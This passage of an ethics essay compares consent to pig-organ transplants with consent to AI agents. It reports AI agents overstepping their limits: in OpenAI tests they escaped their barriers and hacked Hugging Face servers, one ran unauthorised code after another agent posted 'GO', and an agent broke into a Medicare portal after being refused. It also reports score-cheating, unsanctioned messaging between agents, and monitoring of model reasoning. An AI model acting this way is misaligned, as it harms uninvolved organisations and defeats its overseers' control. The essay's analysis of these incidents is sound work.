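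Some ethicists want recipients to agree before the operation to give up their right to withdraw. They compare this to a Ulysses contract, named after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. Psychiatric patients sometimes make such agreements, which authorise doctors to override what they say during a future relapse. Denner objects that a transplant recipient does not expect to lose her judgement. If she refuses a blood test ten years later, she may be thinking clearly, and it is not obvious why her earlier decision should override her refusal.

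The comparison also misplaces the reason for monitoring, which is to protect other people, whereas a psychiatric patient binds herself mainly for her own good. If other people's safety justifies compulsory tests, it does so whether or not the recipient signed anything. If it does not, her signature seems a weak basis for taking her blood by force. The contract is even harder to defend for a child, because the parents would be making a lifelong promise for someone who had never agreed to it.

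Another proposal is to rely on public health powers. *Clinical and ethical considerations for pediatric cardiac xenotransplantation candidates* recommends that trial plans distinguish between withdrawal from research and continuing clinical and public health responsibilities. A recipient could then refuse research biopsies and questionnaires but would still have to cooperate with infection control. The Public Health Service guideline already separates samples for sponsors' own tests from those kept for public health investigations.

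Officials have a strong case for isolating someone who shows signs of a dangerous infection, but the Public Health Service worried about a virus that would spread before anyone showed signs. To detect it, officials would need the power to test healthy people for decades merely because they might be infected. Lawmakers could grant that power, but it would be much more intrusive than ordinary quarantine.

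According to Denner, the bioethicists Christopher Bobier, Daniel Hurst and colleagues oppose any enforcement because they regard the right to withdraw as fundamental. They suggest that if the danger is great enough to require compulsory monitoring, perhaps the transplants should not begin. This is a good challenge to anyone who calls the risk tiny and the monitoring essential. But monitoring may be what makes the risk acceptable, just as fire exits can make a theatre safe enough to open.

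The public-health approach seems the most defensible, provided the powers are narrow. Recipients should be free to leave the research. Officials should be able to compel a test only when they have some evidence of infection, such as an unexplained illness in a contact or a virus in another organ from the same herd. Otherwise, hospitals would have to rely on persuasion and practical help, such as free tests close to home. A silent infection could still spread from someone who refuses testing. If regulators consider that risk too great, they should delay the transplants, as Bobier and colleagues suggest, rather than rely on a consent form to prevent it.

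### Who can accept the risk for everyone else?

One view is that the recipient's partner should also have to consent, because she faces more risk than a stranger does. She might need screening and could even be quarantined. Hurst and colleagues (2024) point out in *Close contacts of xenograft recipients* that caregivers live closely with the patient after the operation but may not get the same education and protection.

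The best objection to requiring a wife's consent is that it would either give her a veto or mean very little. If the operation could not go ahead without her consent, an estranged wife could stop her husband from receiving a kidney that might save his life. A loving wife would be under great pressure to agree, because he might die if she refused. The rule also could not cover a partner the recipient meets five years later, or a colleague who sits next to him at work.

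The Public Health Service instead wants the recipient's contacts to be informed. The recipient is responsible for teaching them about the risk, with the hospital's help if he wants it, and the sponsor should offer his family counselling before he consents. Contacts can then take precautions, which is valuable even if they have no say in the operation.

But telling someone about a risk is not the same as getting her permission. A man who warns his neighbours that he will burn rubbish has not obtained their agreement to the smoke. Relying on the recipient to give the warning also has a practical weakness, because a recipient who has just started a relationship has an obvious reason to put off explaining that he may carry a pig virus. The hospital cannot easily tell his partner itself without breaching his privacy.

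A third view is that a public body should decide for the community. The Public Health Service planned a national committee, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Xenotransplantation, to hold public discussions, review proposed trials and advise the government. It reasoned that because private companies pay for many of the trials, the public might not know about a risk that extends to everyone. The committee's draft report, *Informed Consent in Clinical Research Involving Xenotransplantation*, treats "community consent" as a separate issue from the position of intimate contacts and health workers.

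"Community consent" is a misleading name for a committee's approval of a transplant programme, because someone who opposes the programme has not consented, even if most people agree with the committee. The government received more than 140 comments on its draft guideline and found that they neither uniformly endorsed nor uniformly rejected it. A national committee also has no authority over people abroad, and the Public Health Service acknowledged that the risk crosses borders.

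This objection shows that a committee cannot consent for everyone, but it may still be right for a committee to decide. Governments routinely permit activities that put strangers at some risk, such as flying aircraft over cities, and nobody could run an airline if everyone below had to agree. The risk is justified because it is small, the benefit is large, and somebody accountable has checked both. The same reasoning can apply to pig-organ transplants, but only if the body that decides is independent of the companies and surgeons, publishes its reasons and can stop the programme.

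Contacts should still have a say over what happens to their own bodies, so a hospital that wants blood from a recipient's wife needs her consent. She does not need to approve the transplant, but the hospital should tell her about the risk directly before the operation, with the patient's permission. The hospital could make that permission a condition of taking part.

### The kidney trials of 2025 and 2026

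Most recent activity involves kidneys. The biotechnology company eGenesis has supplied pig kidneys to Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, under expanded access. A second company, United Therapeutics, has started formal trials at NYU Langone Health in New York.

| Programme | Who is eligible | Progress by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| eGenesis, expanded access | Individual patients with kidney failure | Six transplants since March 2024 |
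| EXPAND (United Therapeutics) | Patients with end-stage kidney disease | First transplant announced in November 2025; six planned in the first group |
| EXTEND (United Therapeutics) | Patients who cannot have a human kidney, or who are more likely to die or go without one within five years | First transplant announced in November 2026 |
| RESTORE (eGenesis) | 33 patients aged 50 to 70 on the waiting list for a human kidney | Due to start in early 2027 |

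Results so far are mixed but improving. The first recipient, in 2024, died after 52 days from heart problems that researchers considered unrelated to the transplant, according to HealthDay's *Pig Kidney Kept Man Alive For A Year* (2026). Andrews lived without dialysis for 271 days and later received a human kidney, in January 2026. By September, two of the first five eGenesis patients had received human kidneys. In November, eGenesis announced that Molly Falco, 58, had become the first person to live for a year without dialysis on a pig kidney.

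The clearest published finding on infection concerns Andrews, whose doctors tested for pig pathogens and detected no transmission, according to Daily Tribune's *Pig Kidney Bridge to Human Transplant Marks Medical First* (2026), which summarises their paper in The Lancet. He had an infection after about six months, which led doctors to reduce his immunosuppressive drugs, but the report does not link it to the pig. The eGenesis announcements give no infection results for the other recipients. Bennett's case remains the main documented example of a pig virus reaching a living patient through a transplanted organ, but investigators found no sign that it had infected his own tissues.

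This is encouraging, but there are too few patients to draw firm conclusions. Even if all six eGenesis recipients were free of pig viruses, a true infection rate of 39% would produce the same result about one time in twenty. The risk to the public also depends on the number of transplants. If one transplant in 10,000 led to an infection that could spread, these trials would almost certainly include no such case, but 20,000 transplants a year would cause two on average.

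The two companies also differ in a way that affects third parties. eGenesis has inactivated the retroviruses in its pigs' DNA. United Therapeutics describes ten gene edits in the EXPAND pigs and one in the EXTEND pigs, all meant to prevent rejection or control the organ's growth. Its pigs may still be safe, since the company can screen them and test the recipients. But a patient desperate to leave dialysis will probably care more about how long a kidney lasts than about a remote danger to strangers, so the FDA has to decide whether inactivation is necessary.

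EXPAND applies some of the lessons of TGN1412. United Therapeutics planned to wait 12 weeks between the first and second transplants, and an independent committee will review the first six before the trial continues. A 12-week wait could reveal early rejection or an infection that makes people ill quickly, but not a virus that stays hidden for years. To detect such a virus, the trial relies on monitoring each recipient for life, including for animal infections.

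Samples from the first EXPAND patient should stay in storage until 2075, and the company could go bankrupt long before then, as TeGenero did. *Clinical and ethical considerations for pediatric cardiac xenotransplantation candidates* therefore recommends that, before anyone enrols, the sponsor and the hospital set up a funded plan that continues if the trial closes or the sponsor pulls out.

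## AI agents: what users are told and who has been harmed

A patient who accepts a pig's kidney at least knows which operation the surgeon will perform, but someone who gives an AI agent a goal and lets it choose the actions doesn't know in advance what it will do. Both may also put other people at risk.

### Why nobody can list the failures

Ordinary software follows steps that a programmer wrote down, but an agent chooses its own. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (OpenAI, 2025) includes a sample request to plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four. The user doesn't specify the recipe, the shop, the amount of fish or what to do if the miso is sold out. If the task takes 20 steps and the agent has five sensible options at each, it could proceed in 5²⁰ ways, or about 95 trillion, which is more than any developer can test.

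A developer can warn users about kinds of failure that somebody has seen before, such as overspending or leaking private data, without describing every case. A drug company does the same when it lists liver damage as a side effect without describing every patient whose liver might fail. But agents also fail in new ways. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of them had found the answer they needed days earlier but carried on because they wrongly concluded that the marking scheme required something more. It is hard to imagine a developer listing this kind of failure beforehand.

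An agent also encounters websites, messages and other programs that its developer doesn't control, some of them written by people who want to manipulate it. When ChatGPT agent launched in 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that bad actors might trick agents "in ways we can't predict" (The Decoder, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent*). Other agents can also lead an agent to misbehave, without any human attacker. During the Hugging Face break-in, one agent held back from running unauthorised code on the company's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

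Updates add to the difficulty, because a developer can retrain an agent or rewrite its instructions and keep the same name, whereas a drug's composition stays the same. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents both became more common during a single training run. It also measured how often a model tried to break into infrastructure during the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face incident. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the software and instructions that ChatGPT customers get. A good safety record therefore applies to one combination of model, instructions and safeguards, and may not hold if any of them changes.

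Agents can behave differently even within the same test. Some agents that found the plan to attack Hugging Face joined in, while others wrote notes calling it unethical and left. A developer that ran the test once and saw an agent leave could easily have concluded, wrongly, that its agents would not join such an attack.

OpenAI warns that "future incidents may not resemble this one", but some of these failures are foreseeable. Researchers have known for about a decade that AI systems may cheat to earn a higher score. In OpenAI's example, a program that was supposed to win a boat race instead went round collecting the same targets. In the opening section's terms, cheating is a known harm with an uncertain probability, and only the form it will take is unknown. A developer that warned users only of "unknown risks" would be leaving out a risk it knew about.

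### What users have to accept

When Altman announced ChatGPT agent, he wrote that "we don't know exactly what the impacts are going to be", and described how an attacker might trick an agent into revealing private information or taking actions it shouldn't. He advised people to give the agent only the access it needed for the task. PC Gamer's *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT Agent* (2025) quotes his advice against using it for high-stakes tasks, or with a lot of personal information, until OpenAI had a chance to "study and improve it in the wild".

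That last phrase makes the launch sound a little like a clinical trial, since the company expected to learn about the risks from people already exposed to them. Investigators in first-in-human trials do this too, but they start with a few volunteers and monitor each one closely.

OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers, comes with a blunter warning. A user's transcript of it on Juejin, *OpenClaw Security warning(AI解释)*, describes the program as "a hobby project and still in beta". The warning states that the agent can read files and run actions if the user enables its tools, and that a bad prompt can trick it into doing something unsafe. It advises people who aren't comfortable with basic security not to run the agent, or to get help from someone experienced. It also advises users to keep passwords and other secrets where the agent can't reach them.

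The user then has to answer a question, which reads as follows in a copy of the setup code on Hugging Face: "I understand this is powerful and inherently risky. Continue?" The default answer is no, and the installation stops unless the user changes it. UK Biobank's touch-screen also stopped anyone who refused.

The chip company NVIDIA wrote its own acknowledgement for people who tried OpenClaw at one of its events. The company recommended using test accounts with minimal permissions, limiting the agent's internet access, and removing the agent and cancelling its access afterwards. Participants had to agree that they were "solely responsible" for how they set up the agent and whatever they connected to it.

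| Disclosure | Risks named | Left open | What the user accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Attackers who trick the agent into revealing private data or taking wrong actions | What form the tricks will take, and what the overall impact will be | An experimental product, with advice to limit its access and avoid high-stakes tasks |
| OpenClaw installation | Access to files, and unsafe actions after a bad prompt | Which unsafe actions, and how often | That the program is "powerful and inherently risky" |
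| NVIDIA's OpenClaw demonstration | Lost data, damaged devices and security incidents | What the agent might do to cause them | Sole responsibility for the setup and for every connected account, tool and file |

Altman's statement is the most useful of the three for deciding what to do. He identifies a particular danger, admits that the company can't describe it fully, and gives the user a way to reduce it. OpenClaw's warning is useful for turning away people who shouldn't install the program. The final question is much weaker on its own, because "inherently risky" could equally describe a motorbike. None of the three indicates how often things go wrong, or how many tasks the agent had completed at the time of the warning. The coronavirus volunteers, who had to picture 90,000 infected people in a stadium, got far more help in judging the odds of harm.

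NVIDIA's acknowledgement also disclaims the company's responsibility for losses, as far as the law allows. The Common Rule forbids American researchers from including such a disclaimer in a consent form if it releases them from liability for negligence. The rule doesn't apply to product demonstrations. It is reasonable to hold users responsible for connecting their main email account after NVIDIA advised them to use a test account, but less reasonable to hold them responsible when the agent fails in a way they could not have prevented.

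All three warnings focus on the user's own data, devices and accounts. They include little about strangers, who were the people harmed in the two best-documented incidents of 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It had made them less likely to refuse such work, so that it could measure their full ability, and had set up the test to keep them off the open internet. The agents reached the internet anyway, worked together, and searched other companies' systems for the test's solutions. Over several days they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

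Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test and did not know it was happening. Its own monitoring detected the intrusion, but when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still didn't know whose agents were responsible. The company reported that the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the credentials its services use. It had found no sign that they had tampered with the models and data it hosts for the public, but it was still checking whether they had reached customers' or partners' data. It advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords.

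The harm included a lot of work for people who had no part in OpenAI's test. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, brought in forensic specialists and reported the attack to the police. Its staff also tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models. OpenAI had relaxed the refusals for the agents in its test, but the commercial models still had their full safety filters, which blocked the staff's requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff had to switch to a model they could run themselves.

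Other outsiders were involved. OpenAI (2026) reported in updates to its first notice that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. Another agent took control of part of an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal.

OpenAI had some warning before the break-in at Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant these observations were. They repaired the faults they had found, the hacking tests resumed, and the break-in began within days.

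An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and by 20 July it had connected its agents to the attack. By 21 July it had told Hugging Face and announced its involvement. The software developer Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

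The May observations do not prove that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. A company that runs an enormous number of tests will see many odd results that lead nowhere, and the French scientists who investigated the Rennes trial warned against this kind of hindsight. OpenAI also maintains that it had tested the barriers around the agents. But during these tests it had not switched on its system for monitoring the reasoning that its models write out as they work. OpenAI estimates that the version of this system it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Although the exact course of the attack may have been unforeseeable, OpenAI could have foreseen that agents might get onto the internet, because they had already done so by July.

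*Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) notes that some security researchers blamed human error in setting up the test. If they are right, the incident is weaker evidence that agents are unpredictable and stronger evidence of ordinary carelessness. Both explanations could be true, though. OpenAI found that its models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Agents with an apparently impossible task and a lot of computing time kept trying more extreme methods, and a gap in the barriers allowed those methods to harm someone else.

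OpenAI began stopping the hacking tests on 19 July. It later deactivated the research model that had led the attack, and it encrypted the model's files. The company also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold on 26 August.

The company has also changed its stopping rule. After the most severe kind of alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as does the 2017 European guideline on drug trials, under which a possible link to the drug is enough to stop dosing.

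### The Medicare portal

In the other incident, an internal OpenAI agent had a much more ordinary task, researching medical spending in Australia. It was running without some of the safeguards in the company's public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from government emails and text messages. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

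The files contained combined health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent also read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The government described the effect as minor, but the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called it unacceptable. He said the portal had refused the agent, which "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

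Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, gave people permission to read its statistics by putting them online, and perhaps gave their software permission too. The blocks marked the limit of that permission. As with the Havasupai samples, going beyond the limit was wrong even without any damage.

Services Australia took much longer than Hugging Face to find out.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
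|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | From about 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knew its agent was responsible | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the organisation | By 21 July | 10 September |
| Time from access to notice | About 10 days | 83 days |
| How the organisation found out about the access | Its own monitoring | OpenAI's email |

OpenAI found the Medicare access in a review of old test and training runs that it began after the Hugging Face attack. It waited about four weeks before emailing an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email, so the government was responsible for some of the delay.

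At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. Biotrial made a similar argument after the Rennes trial. The argument has the same weakness here, because the agency could not close the portal or check its own records while OpenAI was collecting facts. Kwon conceded this and said OpenAI had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

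Both incidents happened during OpenAI's own tests and training, with weaker safeguards than its customers get, so they don't show how often a commercial agent does something similar. No customers were involved, so users ignoring a warning can't explain them either. Still, any health policy student might give an agent the Medicare task, and nobody had asked the agent to break in anywhere. Altman's 2025 warning about attackers would not have prepared a user for this, since no attacker was involved.

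### Compensation, inquiries and new duties

By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations around the world of security incidents in which its agents took unintended actions. That number may rise, because OpenAI is reviewing tests of its agents back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon told the Sydney hearing that the company now monitors models in training as they work and will notify people at once. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI told the New South Wales government about a later incident within 48 hours. Anthropic, whose agents have also got into other organisations' websites, searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and told the hearing it had found no similar case in Australia.

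Compensation has been harder to get than an apology. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish complete records of what the agents did and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for researchers to build better defences. He did not sue. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when Jacobs wrote about them, and by December 2026 neither company appeared to have announced a settlement. The computing power would have gone to the whole field, with no share set aside for the people who had to replace their passwords or rebuild servers.

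A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants the court to stop the agents from hacking again, while OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

Australia has gone furthest towards new duties, though most are still plans. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the Medicare incident, but it did not publish the review's findings. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a planned regulator that could penalise companies that do not quickly tell the government about security incidents, or that refuse independent checks of their models. The government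 intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

*Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), published by Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks such incidents, quotes several of the recommendations. One is that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound" reporting. Another is legal protection for developers that report incidents and near misses. A third is a possible new crime of developing a model that does harm and failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare incident. Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether the company would have broken the proposed laws.

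The threat of prosecution and the offer of protection could work against each other. OpenAI found the Medicare access only by searching its old records, and a company that expected to be prosecuted for what it found might search less thoroughly. The government could reduce this problem by punishing companies more heavily for failing to search or report than for an accident they report promptly.

A reporting deadline would also solve only part of the problem. It could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record of the Medicare access and its email to Services Australia, but not the 54 days before that, when OpenAI apparently hadn't noticed that the agent had been in the portal.

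## Which research protections could support open-ended consent to AI agents

In every research case so far, participants were supposed to have some protection besides their own consent. A person who installs an agent may have only the on-screen warning and whatever safeguards the developer chose to add. Research ethics can support open-ended consent to agents only if people can consent to something so unpredictable and someone can build comparable protections for them.

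### Does unpredictability rule out consent?

In *Unpredictability of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2020) claims to prove that nobody can predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than humans, even if they know its final goals. He has also argued that this makes consent impossible, because people cannot consent to actions that neither they nor the system's makers can predict.

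In an interview on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he explained why unpredictability matters for safety. Developers can test a program that only schedules flights, for instance by checking that it never books a departure after the date the traveller needs to arrive. They cannot write such checks for a system that invents new physics.

*AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* makes a similar argument about ordinary products. People accept terms of service for an AI that may later change how it works, so they cannot know what they are accepting when they consent. The paper calls this "radical ignorance", but observes that it also exists in other settings where people do seem able to give informed consent.

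A first-in-human trial is one of those settings. Bromwich and Millum used imaginary trials to show that consent can be valid despite a risk nobody knows about, provided the researcher discloses what she does know. *Autonomy Under Ignorance* (2025) discusses a related argument by Daniel Villiger about treatments that may change a patient in ways she cannot imagine beforehand. There too, ignorance that nobody can remove does not necessarily invalidate the decision.

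Yampolskiy's proof also concerns specific actions, and consent seldom needs that much detail. A shop owner who hires a bookkeeper cannot predict which emails he will write next March. She can still authorise him to keep the books, and she can limit the damage by letting him pay bills but not take out loans. Similarly, someone who lets an agent spend up to $50 on groceries knows what kind of act they are permitting and the most it can cost them, even if they don't know which shop it will use.

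This reply works only if the agent stays within the limit. OpenAI set up its hacking tests to keep the agents off the open internet, but they got onto it anyway. A developer who tells users that an agent "cannot" do something may therefore be sincere but wrong. On Keren and Lev's account, such a mistake threatens consent more than an admitted gap in knowledge does.

The claim that consent is impossible is therefore too strong for an agent whose narrow permissions someone else enforces and has tested. It is much more plausible for a system so capable that nobody can be confident any limit will hold. Yampolskiy might accept part of this distinction, since he supports narrow tools and objects to general superintelligence. According to a 2019 Mind Matters post based on his work, perfectly safe AI is impossible, but developers can make AI safer because they can predict some things about the systems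 they design.

### The cases side by side

The last column of the table describes agents sold to the public, apart from the entry on notice, which comes from OpenAI's two incidents.

| | UK Biobank | Havasupai samples | TGN1412 | Rennes | London challenge trial | Pig organs | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Left open** | Later studies | Later studies | Effects in humans | Effects of repeated high doses | Long-term effects of infection | Infections from the organ | Both actions and effects |
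| **Worst plausible harm** | Exposure of identifiable health records | Stigma and violation of beliefs | Death | Death | Death or lasting illness | Death; an epidemic | Serious loss of money or data; attacks on other systems |
| **Who could bear it** | Participants, relatives, wider groups | Donors and the rest of the tribe | Volunteers | Volunteers | Volunteers and their contacts | Recipient, contacts, the public | Users and strangers |
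| **Prior independent review** | Of the resource, not of each use | University board | Regulator and ethics committee | Regulator and ethics committee | Specialist ethics committee | FDA | Usually none with power to refuse |
| **Staged exposure** | Checks on each project | None | Six men dosed in about an hour | Rising doses, with a large last step | Groups of 3, 7, 3 and 23 | Few patients, with a 12-week first gap in EXPAND | At the developer's discretion |
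| **Notice of new harm** | Late for many after the 2026 breach | None; a member found out by chance | Too late to refuse the drug | Promised, but not given before the sixth dose | Promised in a later study | Lifelong monitoring | About 10 days in one incident, 83 in another |
| **Exit** | Stops most future use | Samples returned after publication | Could not remove the drug | Could refuse later doses | Could not remove the virus | Can leave research, but health risks remain | User can cut off access, but not undo every action |
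| **Compensation** | Possible legal claim | $700,000 settlement | Sponsor went bankrupt | Sponsor's insurance | No-fault insurance in a later study | No general federal guarantee | Depends on contracts and courts |
| **Protection of third parties** | Names removed from data | None for members who gave no blood | Little needed | Little needed | Quarantine | Screening, monitoring, warnings to contacts | Technical limits, which have failed |

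The London trial had the fullest set of protections, but it was too small to show how much they helped. Independent review does not guarantee safety, since both reviewers of the TGN1412 trial missed the danger of dosing the men so close together.

AI agents generally have no equivalent of a research ethics committee, which can refuse to let a study proceed. Developers test their own products and may invite outsiders to attack them, but the outsiders usually cannot stop a launch. On The Great Simplification podcast, Yampolskiy complained that every report on such tests describes a model that lied, cheated and tried to escape, "and then we release it anyway". He was surely exaggerating about every report, but he was right that the power to refuse is missing.

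Some agents do have a weaker form of staged exposure. Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, recommend that developers try agents in sealed test environments and then with trusted testers before releasing them widely. The developer still decides how large each stage is and what result would end it. A launch may also be small because computing power is short, and then nobody may be studying the early users.

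Users of AI agents could get better notice than participants did in any of the trials. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can message every user within minutes and pause every copy at once, whereas a drug company cannot pause a drug that someone has already swallowed. But fast messages help only if someone is looking for harm, and OpenAI overlooked the Medicare access for weeks.

A user can also leave more easily than the TGN1412 volunteers could, because she can disconnect her accounts. But she cannot take back a message that a stranger has read, and leaving gets harder as she comes to depend on the agent, especially if her employer requires her to use it.

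Compensation is less certain. Gabriel and colleagues describe an Air Canada chatbot that mistakenly offered a customer a cheaper bereavement fare in 2022. A tribunal ruled in 2024 that the airline had to honour the offer. The customer was dealing directly with the airline, which had chosen to use the chatbot. But if a user's own agent sends a neighbour's medical letter to the wrong address, the neighbour may have to find out whether the user, the developer or the email company is responsible. She has no equivalent of the no-fault insurance that Imperial arranged for its volunteers.

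Protection for third parties is the weakest. Green (2023) points out in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?* that bystanders hit by self-driving cars are never asked for their consent beforehand. For agents, the closest equivalent to quarantine is a technical barrier between them and other people's systems. The London researchers could see whether a volunteer had left his room, but OpenAI did not realise for days that its agents were inside Hugging Face's servers.

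### Why a click might be enough

Researchers need stricter rules than shopkeepers partly because a study isn't designed to benefit the participant. The Petrie-Flom Center (2023) gives this as the reason American research law protects people more than the ordinary law of medical consent does. A healthy volunteer takes a risk so that others may benefit, whereas someone who asks an agent to find a cheaper phone contract wants it for herself and can judge whether it is worth some trouble.

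Many tasks also carry little risk. If an agent files a newsletter in the wrong folder, the user can move it back. In *Can informed consent to research be adapted to risk?*, Bromwich and Rid argue that even researchers may use a shorter consent process when a study is simple and low-risk. For a study with three blood draws, an investigator can explain the procedure plainly and accept the volunteer's agreement without testing his understanding. By the same reasoning, a user should not have to pass a comprehension test before an agent sorts her newsletters.

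People also accept open-ended risks from other products. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) notes that Steve Jobs did not have to run a decade of trials before launching the iPhone, as he would have for a new cancer drug, even though the phone's effects on society were uncertain. A committee that had to approve every app would delay many useful products to prevent a few bad ones.

But the comparison in the blog is part of a question about why society is so relaxed about information technology, and it can support stricter rules for phones as easily as looser ones for agents. Familiar products also have their own protections. For example, drivers need licences and insurance, and manufacturers have to recall dangerous cars. The comparison shows that a product can be acceptable without an ethics committee, but not that the buyer's consent is enough to make it acceptable.

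### Why it might not be

The company that writes an agent's consent screen usually earns more when people accept it. Researchers also want volunteers to say yes, so someone without a stake in the study reviews the consent form. The Petrie-Flom Center notes that research participants cannot sign away their right to be protected. An adult who buys a product, however, can often accept much worse terms.

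Richards's *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* proposes three conditions under which online consent is most likely to be valid: people make the choice infrequently, they can easily picture the harm, and they have good reason to choose carefully. A decision to install an agent could meet these conditions, but the permission requests that follow probably won't, because a user who has approved 40 harmless requests is unlikely to read the next one closely.

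Asking the user less often also creates risks. Gabriel and colleagues imagine a lawyer who tells an AI assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback. The assistant breaches confidentiality by sending it outside the in-house team that was supposed to see it. One question would have prevented this, but if the lawyer had to answer a question about every message, the assistant would save her little work. It is therefore sensible for the assistant to ask only before actions that could do serious or irreversible harm.

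Even a careful explanation often fails to make people understand the risks. Bromwich and Rid cite interviews with 263 research participants, 63 of whom said their study carried no risk, even though they had been through a research consent process. A typical installation screen probably wouldn't do better, so a developer should not treat a user's click as evidence that the user has understood the danger.

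An agent may also change after a user has consented to it. Someone who accepted an assistant that only drafted messages may find a year later that it can also send them. Hugging Face's *Can AI Be Consentful?*, an article mainly about personal data, proposes permissions that change along with an AI's capabilities and keep people involved in the decisions. This would help if the developer asked the user before adding a capability, but it would do little if the user had to search a settings page to find out about the change.

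The most serious objection concerns people who never consented. The user's direct benefit supports her own consent, but it also gives her a reason to grant the agent wide access, which puts part of the risk on her correspondents and on the websites the agent visits. She may be a good judge of her own interests and still have too little reason to protect theirs.

The two sides are mostly arguing about different tasks. Consent provides nearly all the protection needed when an agent rearranges the user's own calendar and she can undo the changes, but it provides little when an agent runs code on other people's computers. Pozen and Levinson (2026), in the *Columbia Law Review*, distinguish legal strategies that strengthen consent from those that accommodate its failure. A clearer installation screen is an example of the first kind. For an agent with wide access, spending limits, insurance and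 a duty to stop matter more, because they protect people even when consent is inadequate.

### Treating a launch as an experiment

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience operating it to judge its benefits and risks. He draws on David Collingridge's dilemma that a technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows its effects, but may be too entrenched to change by the time people know them. His remedy is to introduce the technology gradually, monitor its effects and keep the ability to change course.

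Two earlier writers on engineering ethics, Martin and Schinzinger, thought such experiments needed informed consent. Van de Poel objects that nobody can identify everyone a technology might affect. Even if somebody could, one person's refusal would block the technology, however large the benefits to others. Van de Poel also argues that the information a rational person would want may not exist yet.

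Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a group of similar people could consent on the public's behalf. Van de Poel replied that if the group must be unanimous, each member again has a veto, and if a majority is enough, it is doubtful whether the result is still informed consent. He therefore turned to the principles behind consent. He sorted the provisions of the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Common Rule under four principles of bioethics and adapted them into sixteen conditions.

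| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. Use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first<br>2. Monitor data and risks, with attention to privacy<br>3. Be able and willing to adapt or stop<br>4. Contain risks as far as reasonably possible<br>5. Scale up deliberately<br>6. Stay flexible and avoid becoming locked in<br>7. Do not undermine society's resilience |
| Doing good | 8. Have reason to expect social benefits<br>9. Divide responsibilities clearly |
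| Respecting autonomy | 10. Inform the people affected<br>11. Get approval from democratically legitimate bodies<br>12. Let the people affected influence the experiment<br>13. Let them withdraw |
| Justice | 14. Protect vulnerable people, or make sure they benefit<br>15. Distribute hazards and benefits fairly<br>16. Reverse harm, or compensate for it |

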